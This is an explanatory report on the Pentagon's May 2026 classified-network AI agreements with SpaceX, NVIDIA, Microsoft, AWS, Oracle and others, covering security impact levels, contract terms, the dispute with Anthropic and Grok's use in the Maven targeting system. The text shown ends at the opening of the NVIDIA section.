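# What SpaceX, NVIDIA, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle supply under the Pentagon's May 2026 classified AI agreements

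## What the Pentagon announced on May 1, 2026

On May 1, 2026, the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to put commercial artificial intelligence on its classified networks, the closed computer systems the military uses for secret information. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm) and Oracle. The department named the first seven in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only advanced AI model approved to run on those networks, and by May the Pentagon was trying to remove it.

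### The release

The Pentagon announced the May agreements in a five-paragraph press release issued under the name War Department. President Trump gave the department that name by executive order in 2025, but an official change would require an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

The Pentagon calls all eight companies "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies". "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current general-purpose models. The companies will deploy their "advanced AI capabilities" on the classified networks "for lawful operational use" and "provide resources to deploy their capabilities on both IL6 and IL7 environments", two security levels explained below. The Pentagon expects the technology to help staff combine data, understand a situation and make decisions, and it lists three fields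 of use: warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", meaning the department's own administration. It also promises an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Vendor lock means that a customer has built so much around one supplier's product that leaving would be slow and expensive.

The release contains no prices, dates or product names. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

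The Pentagon does not define "lawful operational use" in the release. Federal News Network, in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, identified it as the standard at the center of the department's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for anything the law permits, and Anthropic wanted two further prohibitions. The phrase therefore suggests that the eight companies accepted the law as the limit. Only the contracts could show whether each company accepted it without qualification, and the Pentagon does not quote them in the release.

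One paragraph of the release covers GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon website where service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Vincent reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models joined it on August 31, 2026. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in the first five months. This shows that the department's staff will use AI when they have it, but the figures cover only unclassified work, not use on the classified networks. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, told Federal News Network that the department wants to extend GenAI.mil to IL6 and IL7 as well.

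### Impact Levels 6 and 7

An Impact Level is the Pentagon's rating for a cloud system, based on how sensitive its data may be and how much harm a breach would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, defines four levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Level 2 is for public and other low-risk data. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government may not simply release. Level 5 is for more sensitive controlled unclassified information and for unclassified data from national security systems. GenAI.mil operates at Level 5.

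Impact Level 6 (IL6) is for classified information up to secret. It differs physically from Level 5 because DISA requires the whole infrastructure of an IL6 cloud to be dedicated and separate from the provider's other infrastructure, so a company cannot set aside part of its ordinary data center. Users connect over SIPRNet, the military's network for secret communications, or other approved circuits. In *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, Microsoft describes its IL6 cloud as having three regions more than 500 miles apart, a direct connection to SIPRNet, and a staff of US citizens with security clearances.

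Impact Level 7 (IL7) is less clearly defined. DefenseScoop, in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, describes it as the most stringent level, for top secret, highly sensitive or critical national security information. Federal News Network refers only to "highly restricted data". Breaking Defense calls IL7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DISA's January 2025 guide supports that description, since it has no Level 7 and states that missions above secret "are not covered" and must follow other Pentagon policies. An older edition, the *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016), also excludes missions above secret and adds that the intelligence agencies offer approved cloud services for them. Knox Systems, a compliance vendor, dates a newer edition to December 2025 in *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), and that edition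 may include a Level 7.

"IL6" in the release refers to a published standard, so an outsider can check a company's claims against it. The Pentagon has defined "IL7" less openly. Most reporters took it to mean "top secret and above", which is the most natural reading. But having an approved top-secret cloud does not prove that a company holds an "IL7 authorization", and a claim that it does needs its own source.

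### The four layers of a classified AI system

A chatbot looks like one product. It takes at least four things to run one, and different companies often supply them.

Chips are the bottom layer. Large AI models need processors that can do enormous numbers of multiplications at once, and NVIDIA is the best-known designer of them. The next layer is the data center, with its buildings, power, servers and network, and the cloud software that divides the machines among users and controls what each user may do. A classified cloud region is a group of data centers, cut off from the public internet, that a cloud company runs for classified work.

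The third layer is the model, a set of files containing its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers of open models let anyone download, run and modify those files, while developers of proprietary models, such as Claude, keep control of the weights. The last layer is the application, the program a person sees. Examples include GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System, a military platform for intelligence analysis and targeting support made by the software company Palantir. Maven runs other companies' models.

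Suppose an intelligence analyst wants to know whether traffic at a foreign port changed last month. She types the question into an application on a secret network. The application searches the reports she has clearance to read, combines those that mention the port with her question into one long text, and sends it to a classified cloud region. The cloud software there checks that the request comes from a permitted user and sends it to a server with available capacity. The server's chips already hold a copy of the AI model's weights in memory. They convert the text into numbers, combine those numbers with the weights, and generate the answer one word or part of a word at a time. The answer travels back over the network to the application, which displays it, ideally with links to the reports it draws on.

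None of these steps uses the public internet, which is the biggest difference between classified AI and ordinary AI. Someone using a chatbot at home sends questions to wherever the company keeps its model. The analyst cannot do that, so someone must bring a copy of the model's weights into the closed region, which must have enough suitable chips to run them. A model company with no classified data centers therefore needs a partner that has them, and a cloud company with excellent classified data centers may have no leading model of its own.

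DISA treats such pairings as routine. Its guide covers the case where company A sells a finished application that runs on company B's cloud. The application benefits from B's existing approval, but A must still get approval for its own part.

In Maven, the Pentagon replaced the model layer and kept the application. Maven used to run Claude, but by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved all of the Maven work to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, whom Vincent quotes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Maven's users were by then working with ChatGPT and Grok. Michael, who has a stake in the switch, said they liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both.

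### Why the Pentagon wanted more suppliers

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok. DefenseScoop reports that only Anthropic, of these four, also had its models used in classified work, through its partnership with Palantir. For a time, the department therefore relied on Anthropic alone for frontier AI on classified systems.

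Michael dates the alarm to January 2026. After the US raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic calls the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a hint that access might end. In an interview, Michael recalled wondering what would happen if the software refused a task in the middle of the next operation (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

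Negotiations over terms were already going badly. The Pentagon was pressing all four companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic held out for two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official replied that both categories have wide gray areas and that the military could not negotiate its uses one at a time (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The two sides disagreed about who should decide the hard cases, whether or not the Pentagon planned to do either of the things Anthropic wanted to exclude.

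At the end of February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Toropin (2026) reports in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* that the Pentagon formally notified the company of that designation on March 5. The label, which the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, bars contractors from using Claude in military work. In August, a federal judge in California found the Pentagon's action illegal, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Huamani (2026) covers both rulings in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic requested a rehearing in October, and the request was still undecided when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive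 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on November 20.

The dispute with Anthropic explains the timing of the May agreements better than the policy behind them. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model would have been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the leading AI company changes so often that any single supplier may fall behind. In March he had told Ma's interviewers that he wanted all the companies, on identical terms, for redundancy. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who once advised the Pentagon, gave DefenseScoop another reason to use several models, saying that people who can ask them the same question learn sooner how far to trust each one.

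### Eight companies, one label

However, a backup supplier protects only the layer it supplies. A second model protects the Pentagon if the first model's maker withdraws. A second cloud would not help in that case, but it would if a data center failed or a hosting contract went wrong. How much independence the May agreements gave the Pentagon therefore depends on which layer each company supplies.

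In the release, the Pentagon assigns no particular task to any of the eight companies. It calls them all "frontier" AI companies and says they will deploy "their capabilities", although they include a rocket and satellite company, a chip designer, three firms that rent out computing power, and the developers of ChatGPT and Gemini. Some of the eight work on more than one layer (Google has its own model and its own cloud), so a company's general line of business does not establish what it agreed to supply.

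Michael came closest to sorting the companies by type. On the day of the announcement, he told CNBC that the department had signed up open-source providers, "the proprietary model companies, and the infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS". The grouping is loose, because "like" leaves room for other infrastructure companies and a company that hosts models may also supply its own. He did not say where SpaceX, NVIDIA or Oracle belonged.

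## Agreement, contract, authorization and deployment

News outlets described the events of May 1 differently. Breaking Defense wrote in its headline that the Pentagon "clears" eight firms, Federal News Network wrote that it "strikes deals" with them, and TechSpot wrote that it had "finalized" a set of agreements. Clearing a system for a network, agreeing on terms and finalizing a contract are separate acts, and for most of the eight companies, outsiders could not tell which had taken place.

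### Four steps, in no fixed order

An agreement on terms of use settles what a customer may do with a product, such as whether the military may use a model to help choose targets. It does not necessarily commit either side to buy or deliver anything.

A contract obliges the company to do specified work and the government to pay for it. The July 2025 deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were contracts in this sense. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting. The figure of $200 million per company is a ceiling, so it does not show how much the Pentagon has paid.

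Authorization is the official security approval a system needs before it may run on a given network. Each approval covers a particular system at a particular level of secrecy, so a chatbot approved for unclassified work at Impact Level 5 needs a separate approval for secret work at Impact Level 6. A system is deployed when people on the network can use it.

A company would normally go through these steps in the order above, but it does not have to. A cloud provider may hold authorization for a secret data center years before it agrees to anything about AI. Deployment can also continue after an agreement ends. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon on terms of use collapsed in February 2026, but the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran on May 1, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThePrint as *Tech firms including Microsoft & Amazon hand Pentagon more control*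 (2026). Anthropic was therefore missing from the Pentagon's list while its model was in daily use on the networks in question, and some companies on the list had nothing running there.

### How far the companies had got by May 1

The best evidence on contracts is a Pentagon spokesperson's statement to Breaking Defense that some of the eight firms were already on contract and others were finalizing the details. The spokesperson did not say which firms were in which group. Breaking Defense also reported that the Pentagon had not specified how much, "if anything", the companies would receive, so some of the agreements may involve no payment.

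The reports conflict on authorization. Breaking Defense wrote that the eight companies' AIs "are now approved" for networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. DefenseScoop found it unclear whether all eight had full authorization or some were on a faster path towards it, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions that day. DefenseScoop's caution looks right. The Pentagon wrote in its release that the companies "will provide resources to deploy", a promise of later work, and at least one of the eight had no product on the market to approve.

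That company was Reflection, a startup founded by former Google DeepMind researchers. It plans to make open models but had not yet released one. TechSpot quotes a statement in which a spokeswoman called the deal a "shared understanding" with the Pentagon and "a first step". Her wording fits an agreement on terms better than a purchase. Reflection may have shown the Pentagon an unreleased model, but neither side has mentioned one.

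OpenAI was further along, having announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic at the end of February, according to Scientific American. Two months later, on the day the Pentagon named it among the eight, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that its tools were not yet deployed on classified defense networks, though the work was under way. In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September 10, Maven's users had ChatGPT. OpenAI took somewhere between two and six months to go from signing a deal to having software working on a classified network, even with the military in a hurry.

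Deployment was also delayed on the unclassified portal GenAI.mil. When it opened with Gemini, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon be added. In mid-June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that OpenAI still expected to launch there in "early July". ChatGPT went live on August 31, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. By then OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract for more than a year. The dispute over terms ended the plan to add Claude.

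The public evidence from May about Amazon Web Services (AWS) concerns the terms of its agreement. Bloomberg, citing two unnamed Pentagon officials, reported that the department negotiated with AWS late into Thursday, April 30, the night before the announcement. Tim Barrett, an AWS spokesperson, said the company looked forward to "building AI solutions" for the department and gave no details of the deal. Negotiators can settle permitted uses in an evening, but a new AI system could hardly have passed a security review by the next morning. If AWS had anything ready for classified use on May 1, the Pentagon had approved it before the talks ended.

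### What "lawful operational use" permits

Software companies usually attach a usage policy to their products that lists what customers may not do. The plainest reading of a "lawful operational use" standard is that the company gives up its own list and the customer may do anything the law allows. Bloomberg gave help with targeting in secret combat operations as an example of what the deals might cover. It also reported, citing one unnamed person, that NVIDIA had agreed to impose no restrictions on its models beyond those in US law and the Constitution.

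The Pentagon holds that suppliers should not add their own limits to those in the law. Its March statement on Anthropic, which Toropin quotes, called the military's ability to use technology for all lawful purposes "one fundamental principle". Jerry McGinn, who studies the defense industry at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) that such a standoff was unusual, since contractors do not normally dictate to the Pentagon how to use what it buys. Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown analyst, approved of the Pentagon's wording, telling DefenseScoop that putting "lawful" up front acknowledged public anxiety about the technology.

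In a February interview with CBS News, quoted by Michigan Public, Emil Michael argued that Anthropic's two exceptions were unnecessary because existing law and the Pentagon's own policies already ruled out both uses. He said the public has to "trust your military to do the right thing".

This answer conflates law and policy, but the phrase in the May release mentions only law. The main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is looser than a ban, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive. Using a weapon that broke today's directive but no statute would arguably still count as a lawful use, and a supplier that had accepted the law as its only limit would have no contractual ground to object.

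Some of what critics would call mass surveillance may be legal. Government agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. An agency that used an AI model to search millions of those records might break no law, even though it would be doing much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can accept the Pentagon's standard and still obtain extra wording. After a backlash from the public and its own staff, OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon on additional language about domestic surveillance, though they had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change on March 3. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the language's reference to "intentional" surveillance was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted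 that the contract contained a reported provision keeping OpenAI's tools from agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). Carson is not neutral, because Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded, but he raised a real problem, since outsiders were arguing about clauses they had not seen.

According to TechSpot, several of the eight companies, which it does not name, have said that their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. These assurances bind the Pentagon only if the contracts contain them. NVIDIA's reported terms extend to the development of autonomous weapons, which suggests that its contract does not rule out that use.

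### Senator Warren's questions

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, raised these objections with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter dated July 6, 2026. Warren (2026) argued that any standard allowing all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. Her reasons were that the Pentagon regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information, and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. She and Michael directly disagree on the second point, unless he was relying on policy alone.

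She also complained about secrecy. Two months after the announcement, she wrote, the Pentagon had told Congress and the public nothing about the substance of the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight contracts, including changes that either side proposed during the talks, and for an explanation of any differences between them. She wanted to know whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February 28, how xAI's February terms differed from those of May, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection when it had no public model. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies a narrower clause that it had refused to offer Anthropic. If it had, its refusal would look more like a quarrel with Anthropic than an application of its stated principle that no supplier may set limits.

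Warren requested answers by July 20, in unclassified form as far as possible. Hegseth had already stated the department's general position to Congress on April 30, the day before the announcement, saying "We follow the law and humans make decisions" and "AI is not making lethal decisions." Those remarks describe the Pentagon's current practice and don't answer Warren's question about what the contracts would let it do later.

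The eight companies probably accepted a common standard but signed different documents, though the evidence is indirect. Michael said in March that he wanted every company on the same terms, and the Pentagon used one phrase for all eight in its release. But OpenAI negotiated its own surveillance language, and the terms reported for NVIDIA deal with licenses for AI models, which would matter much less in an agreement with a company that mainly rents out computers.

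Some contract text became public in September through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the news site The Intercept. Biddle describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and later amendments to those contracts. One document reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other three companies' equivalent documents. The release does not cover Microsoft, AWS, NVIDIA or Oracle, none of which had one of the 2025 contracts. It involves SpaceX only through xAI, which SpaceX has since absorbed.

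One of the released files is an amendment to OpenAI's contract in which the Pentagon asks for a version of the company's AI with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. Whether OpenAI ever signed that clause is disputed. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted the amendment that day. OpenAI says the released text was an earlier draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the Pentagon removed it before signing. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the text as the signed version, then within hours told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation. The request covered only final contracts, and none of the files is labeled a draft.

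### The move off Anthropic

Whether the May agreements achieved their purpose depends on deployment, and the clearest test is how quickly the Pentagon could do without Claude. At the end of February, it had given itself six months to stop using it. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

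On September 10, about two weeks after the six months ran out, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other suppliers. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and he expected the rest to move by the end of September. Vincent, who reported the remarks, understood him to mean the military's classified systems. Michael did not say what he was counting, and 90% of systems could be a very different amount of work from 90% of users or queries. The remaining 10% may well include the systems that are hardest to convert. The figure is an estimate from the official in charge of the move, who had good reason to present it as a success.

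The Maven date means that users of a classified targeting platform probably had a replacement for Claude before ChatGPT opened on the unclassified portal. The Pentagon evidently moved first where it depended most on Anthropic, rather than working up from the least secret network to the most secret. ChatGPT and Grok were both running in Maven by September, so at least two of the companies on the May list had models deployed on classified systems. Michael did not give a similar account of the other six.

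A model deployed on a government network can still be less useful there than outside it. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official said the portal had no programming interface and could not work inside an email inbox. Those complaints concern unclassified work, but a closed network only adds restrictions.

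The Pentagon may also not have fully followed its own ban on Anthropic. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's then-unreleased Mythos model despite the ban. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the blacklisting, a ruling that Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The ruling came five days before Michael's target date for finishing the migration.

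## SpaceX: Grok models, and separate talks on computing power

SpaceX, which launches rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink, has also owned xAI, the maker of the Grok models, since February 2026. Nearly all the public evidence about SpaceX's part in the May agreements concerns Grok. SpaceX also rents out data centers on a huge scale, and in July it was negotiating to supply the Pentagon with computing power. News of those negotiations came eleven weeks after the May announcement.

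### One supplier, several names

Elon Musk ran xAI as a separate company until SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it. *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity* (Edwards, 2026) describes the purchase as an effort to combine AI development with launch and satellite communications in one company. SpaceX folded xAI into an arm called SpaceXAI, according to Scientific American. In June, SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public.

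The name xAI remained in use after the purchase. Two months after the merger, the civil rights organization NAACP named xAI as a defendant in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power the company's data centers. The company was still filing court papers as xAI in October. The Pentagon has used another name, Starshield AI, for the supplier of Grok on its GenAI.mil portal.

Reports that SpaceX signed the May agreement and reports that xAI did therefore describe the same supplier, and a list that includes both names counts it twice. The Pentagon listed SpaceX, the parent company. Warren wrote "SpaceX (which now includes xAI)" in her letter to Hegseth, and Curry (2026) wrote "SpaceX through xAI" in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*.

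Four days after the announcement, Curry also predicted that the Pentagon would get AI models from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, and infrastructure from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. He cited no contract or official, so his prediction is weak evidence on its own. But for SpaceX, it is consistent with almost everything the Pentagon and xAI had done together since 2025.

### From the 2025 contract to GenAI.mil

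The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded xAI one of its four AI contracts of July 2025. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that xAI and the three other winners were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. When xAI won the contract, Grok had recently produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments after an update, and President Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies during a public quarrel with him.

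xAI launched a line of government products right after the award. In its announcement, xAI offered agencies the "Grok family of products", including Grok 4, its most advanced model at the time, and a search tool. These are models and software. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, in CDAO's own announcement of the 2025 awards, said it was also giving staff access to many recent generative models through platforms they already used, among them the Maven Smart System. Grok later reached classified users by that route.

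At the end of 2025 the Pentagon also chose Grok for GenAI.mil. xAI said its systems would be available there at Impact Level 5 and would serve "critical mission use cases", which it did not specify. According to Stocktwits' *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk's xAI To Power Military AI Platform*, the plan was to begin in early 2026 and give users live information from X, Musk's social network.

Classified use required separate terms. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (February 23, 2026) reported that xAI had signed an agreement allowing the military to use Grok on classified systems. A defense official confirmed the agreement, and xAI did not respond to requests for comment. The company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was resisting. Axios could not establish at the time whether Grok could fully replace Claude or how long the switch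 would take.

xAI had agreed to classified use more than two months before the Pentagon put SpaceX on its May list, so the May announcement does not prove that SpaceX made a wholly new deal. The May agreement may have replaced the February one, extended it to more networks, or simply put it under the new owner's name. The documents on xAI's classified work could show which of these happened, but The Intercept was still waiting for them in September.

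Grok reached GenAI.mil on August 31, well after the early-2026 target. In the announcement, the Department of War described a chat product that lets users choose between faster and more careful answers, keep long-running projects, and save reusable instructions. The department's examples were office work, such as supply planning for logisticians and market research for staff who buy equipment. The announcement did not mention the promised feed from X.

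The Pentagon added that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil since it opened nine months earlier. Basenor's blog post *Pentagon Deploys xAI's Grok for Government to 1.7M Users* presents this as a figure for Grok, but those people had signed on to the portal before Grok was available there. The Pentagon's announcement gave no figure for how many of them have tried Grok since.

### Grok in Maven

The fullest official account of Grok's classified use comes from an environmental lawsuit, in which the NAACP accuses xAI of running gas turbines near Southaven, Mississippi, without the required air permits. xAI says that the turbines are temporary and that state regulators approved them. On June 15, 2026, the federal government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing, among other things, that a shutdown would harm national security. It attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's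 AI chief.

Stanley said that the Pentagon had deployed Grok in Maven for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment" (quoted in Terrill, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, 2026). The version in use was the "Grok Gov Model". In the memorandum accompanying the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the government's lawyers say that this model has features no other frontier model offers, but they do not name them.

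Stanley also called Grok one of four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work, and "one of just three" suited to critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. This is the best official evidence of what SpaceX supplies, because it shows the official in charge of the Pentagon's AI describing the company's product as a model six weeks after the May announcement. But saying that Grok is suited to those networks is a weaker claim than saying that it runs on them. The passages that the Justice Department quotes do not identify the other two models.

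Maven itself certainly runs at the highest level, since Stanley wrote that its users process nearly two billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day on the top-secret network. He put that at roughly 1.5 billion words. The figure covers all of Maven's users, so it doesn't measure how much work Grok does.

News coverage focused on another of his claims, about the strikes on Iran. Stanley declared that American forces had used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign there, and called this "a testament" to the efficiency Grok had made possible. The Justice Department's lawyers wrote that Grok, through Maven, had enabled the strikes. Agence France-Presse, in a report Space War published as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, attributed them to Maven itself. The two accounts differ substantially because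 Maven was also running Claude.

The dates make it hard to give Grok most of the credit for the strikes. Terrill places them in the first four days of the war, which was under way by mid-March. News of xAI's classified agreement appeared only on February 23, and by Stanley's own account, the move off Anthropic's products had not begun as of March 17. Perhaps the Pentagon added Grok to Maven within days or weeks of signing and ran it alongside Claude. In that case Grok contributed to the strikes, but how much is unknown, and Terrill notes that Stanley did not explain how operators had used it.

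The government also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, since it was trying to stop a lawsuit. Stanley made his statement under oath, which gives some support to the factual claim that Grok was deployed in Maven. The oath gives less support to "a testament to" and "critical", which are judgments.

xAI repeated the point in its own interest in October. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) describes a brief in which the company told a federal appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in a current conflict. The brief did not name the conflict, and it cited declarations already filed in the lower court. It is therefore a restatement by the supplier and adds no independent confirmation.

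A model on a top-secret network has to run on computers inside that network, though both filings could leave the impression that the Southaven data centers process the military's classified queries. xAI predicted in its brief that Grok would "effectively cease to function" if the court ordered the turbines off. But according to Terrill, Stanley warned that xAI would lose capacity to train and develop future versions. Southaven is therefore important to the next Grok, but the copy in Maven could probably keep running for some time without it. In summarizing the declaration, the Justice Department did not say whose classified data centers hold that copy.

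Vincent quotes Emil Michael as saying in September that Maven's users found Grok "way faster" than its rivals. This is an official's summary of what users had told him or his staff, and Michael cited no test. He did not say which versions the users compared, on what tasks, or whether the faster answers were as accurate.

Speed also depends on more than the model. A system answers faster when it has more chips, has fewer users, or is set to reason for less time before replying. The version of Grok on GenAI.mil has a "Fast" mode and an "Expert" mode, and if the Maven version has something similar, the setting could explain part of the difference. Michael's remark is therefore weak evidence about which model is better.

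### The July talks on computing power

On July 17, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX was in talks to provide the Pentagon with data center capacity for running AI models. Edwards, summarizing the report, writes that the deal could be worth billions of dollars and that people familiar with the discussions said it could still fall through. The Pentagon wanted cloud capacity for divisions such as the National Security Agency and for service members who use AI in their daily work. It was also asking Congress for $30 billion for a program to buy advanced AI chips.

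Such a deal would add data centers to what SpaceX supplies, and the Pentagon could run other companies' models in them. eWeek's *SpaceX Could Challenge AWS, Microsoft and Google in Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) describes the proposal as giving the Pentagon access to SpaceX's data centers to train and run models.

*SpaceX reportedly eyes Pentagon AI infrastructure deal* (Chen, 2026) describes the talks as a potential expansion of SpaceX's role from launch and satellite communications into AI infrastructure. The description omits Grok, but it suggests that SpaceX was not yet supplying the Pentagon with data centers in July. If the May agreement had already included them, the two sides would have had less to negotiate. But a company could sign general terms first and sell a particular service under them later. The public evidence indicates that SpaceX hoped to sell computing power to the Pentagon,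 but does not show that the May agreement included it.

Fortune (2026) recounts that xAI built Colossus, its first large group of AI computers, in only 122 days by converting an existing factory, and opened it in 2024. After the merger, SpaceX began renting computing capacity to private customers that compete with Grok. According to Wccftech, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for access to 220,000 NVIDIA processors through May 2029, and Google agreed to pay about $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

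Reflection, the startup on the May list that had no public model, also rents computing power from SpaceX. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection will pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for chips in Colossus 2, a newer data center, or about $6.3 billion if the deal runs its full term. Both companies signed with the Pentagon, but this is a commercial deal between them and is not evidence that the Pentagon assigned SpaceX to host Reflection's models on classified networks.

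These leases explain why people describe SpaceX as an infrastructure company. xAI told the appeals court that its Southaven facilities support Claude and Gemini as well as Grok. The government defended the site's power supply for the sake of Grok, but this also protected electricity for Anthropic, which it had labeled a supply chain risk.

Because of the separation that Impact Level 6 requires, SpaceX would have to build or set aside a data center for secret work that serves neither Anthropic nor Google, and get it approved. Unclassified work would be easier to arrange. Accounts of the July talks do not make clear whether the two sides had classified or unclassified work in mind, and the customers mentioned, the National Security Agency and ordinary service members, are consistent with either.

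By early December 2026 there was no public report that SpaceX and the Pentagon had signed a computing deal or that their talks had collapsed. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter and overtook Starlink's. She attributes the growth to computing leases, Grok, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. She doesn't list a Pentagon deal, but that is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because a deal signed in the autumn might not have produced any revenue yet, and a classified one might never appear under its own name.

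### Starlink and Starshield

The Pentagon's May release doesn't mention satellites or rockets. The idea that the agreement covers them comes partly from the name Starshield AI. Starshield began as SpaceX's government version of Starlink, with added encryption and security. When the Pentagon announced "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" in August, Basenor concluded that the model reaches users over Starshield's secure network and that this had made the model's Level 5 approval possible.

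The Pentagon did not say so. It announced a chat service and did not mention satellites. Vincent explains that Level 5 approval applies to the environments that store and process sensitive unclassified data. Gemini and ChatGPT have the same approval on the same portal, and neither Google nor OpenAI needed SpaceX's satellites to get it. More likely, SpaceX now also gives its government AI products a brand that its military customers already know.

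The Pentagon buys satellite services from SpaceX under other contracts. Edwards lists one separately from the May agreement, a Space Force deal worth up to $4.16 billion to develop a system for tracking moving aircraft from orbit. SpaceX satellites may well carry some of the traffic between a user in the field and a classified data center, but the Pentagon would most likely pay for that link under a communications contract, whichever company's model the user was using.

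## NVIDIA: open models, and the question of chips

NVIDIA's agreement covers Nemotron, its own family of open AI models, according to *Top AI Companies Agree to Pentagon Deals for Classified Work*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. NVIDIA is the world's biggest chip company, but its processors reach the military by other routes, most of which existed before May.

### Chips, software or models

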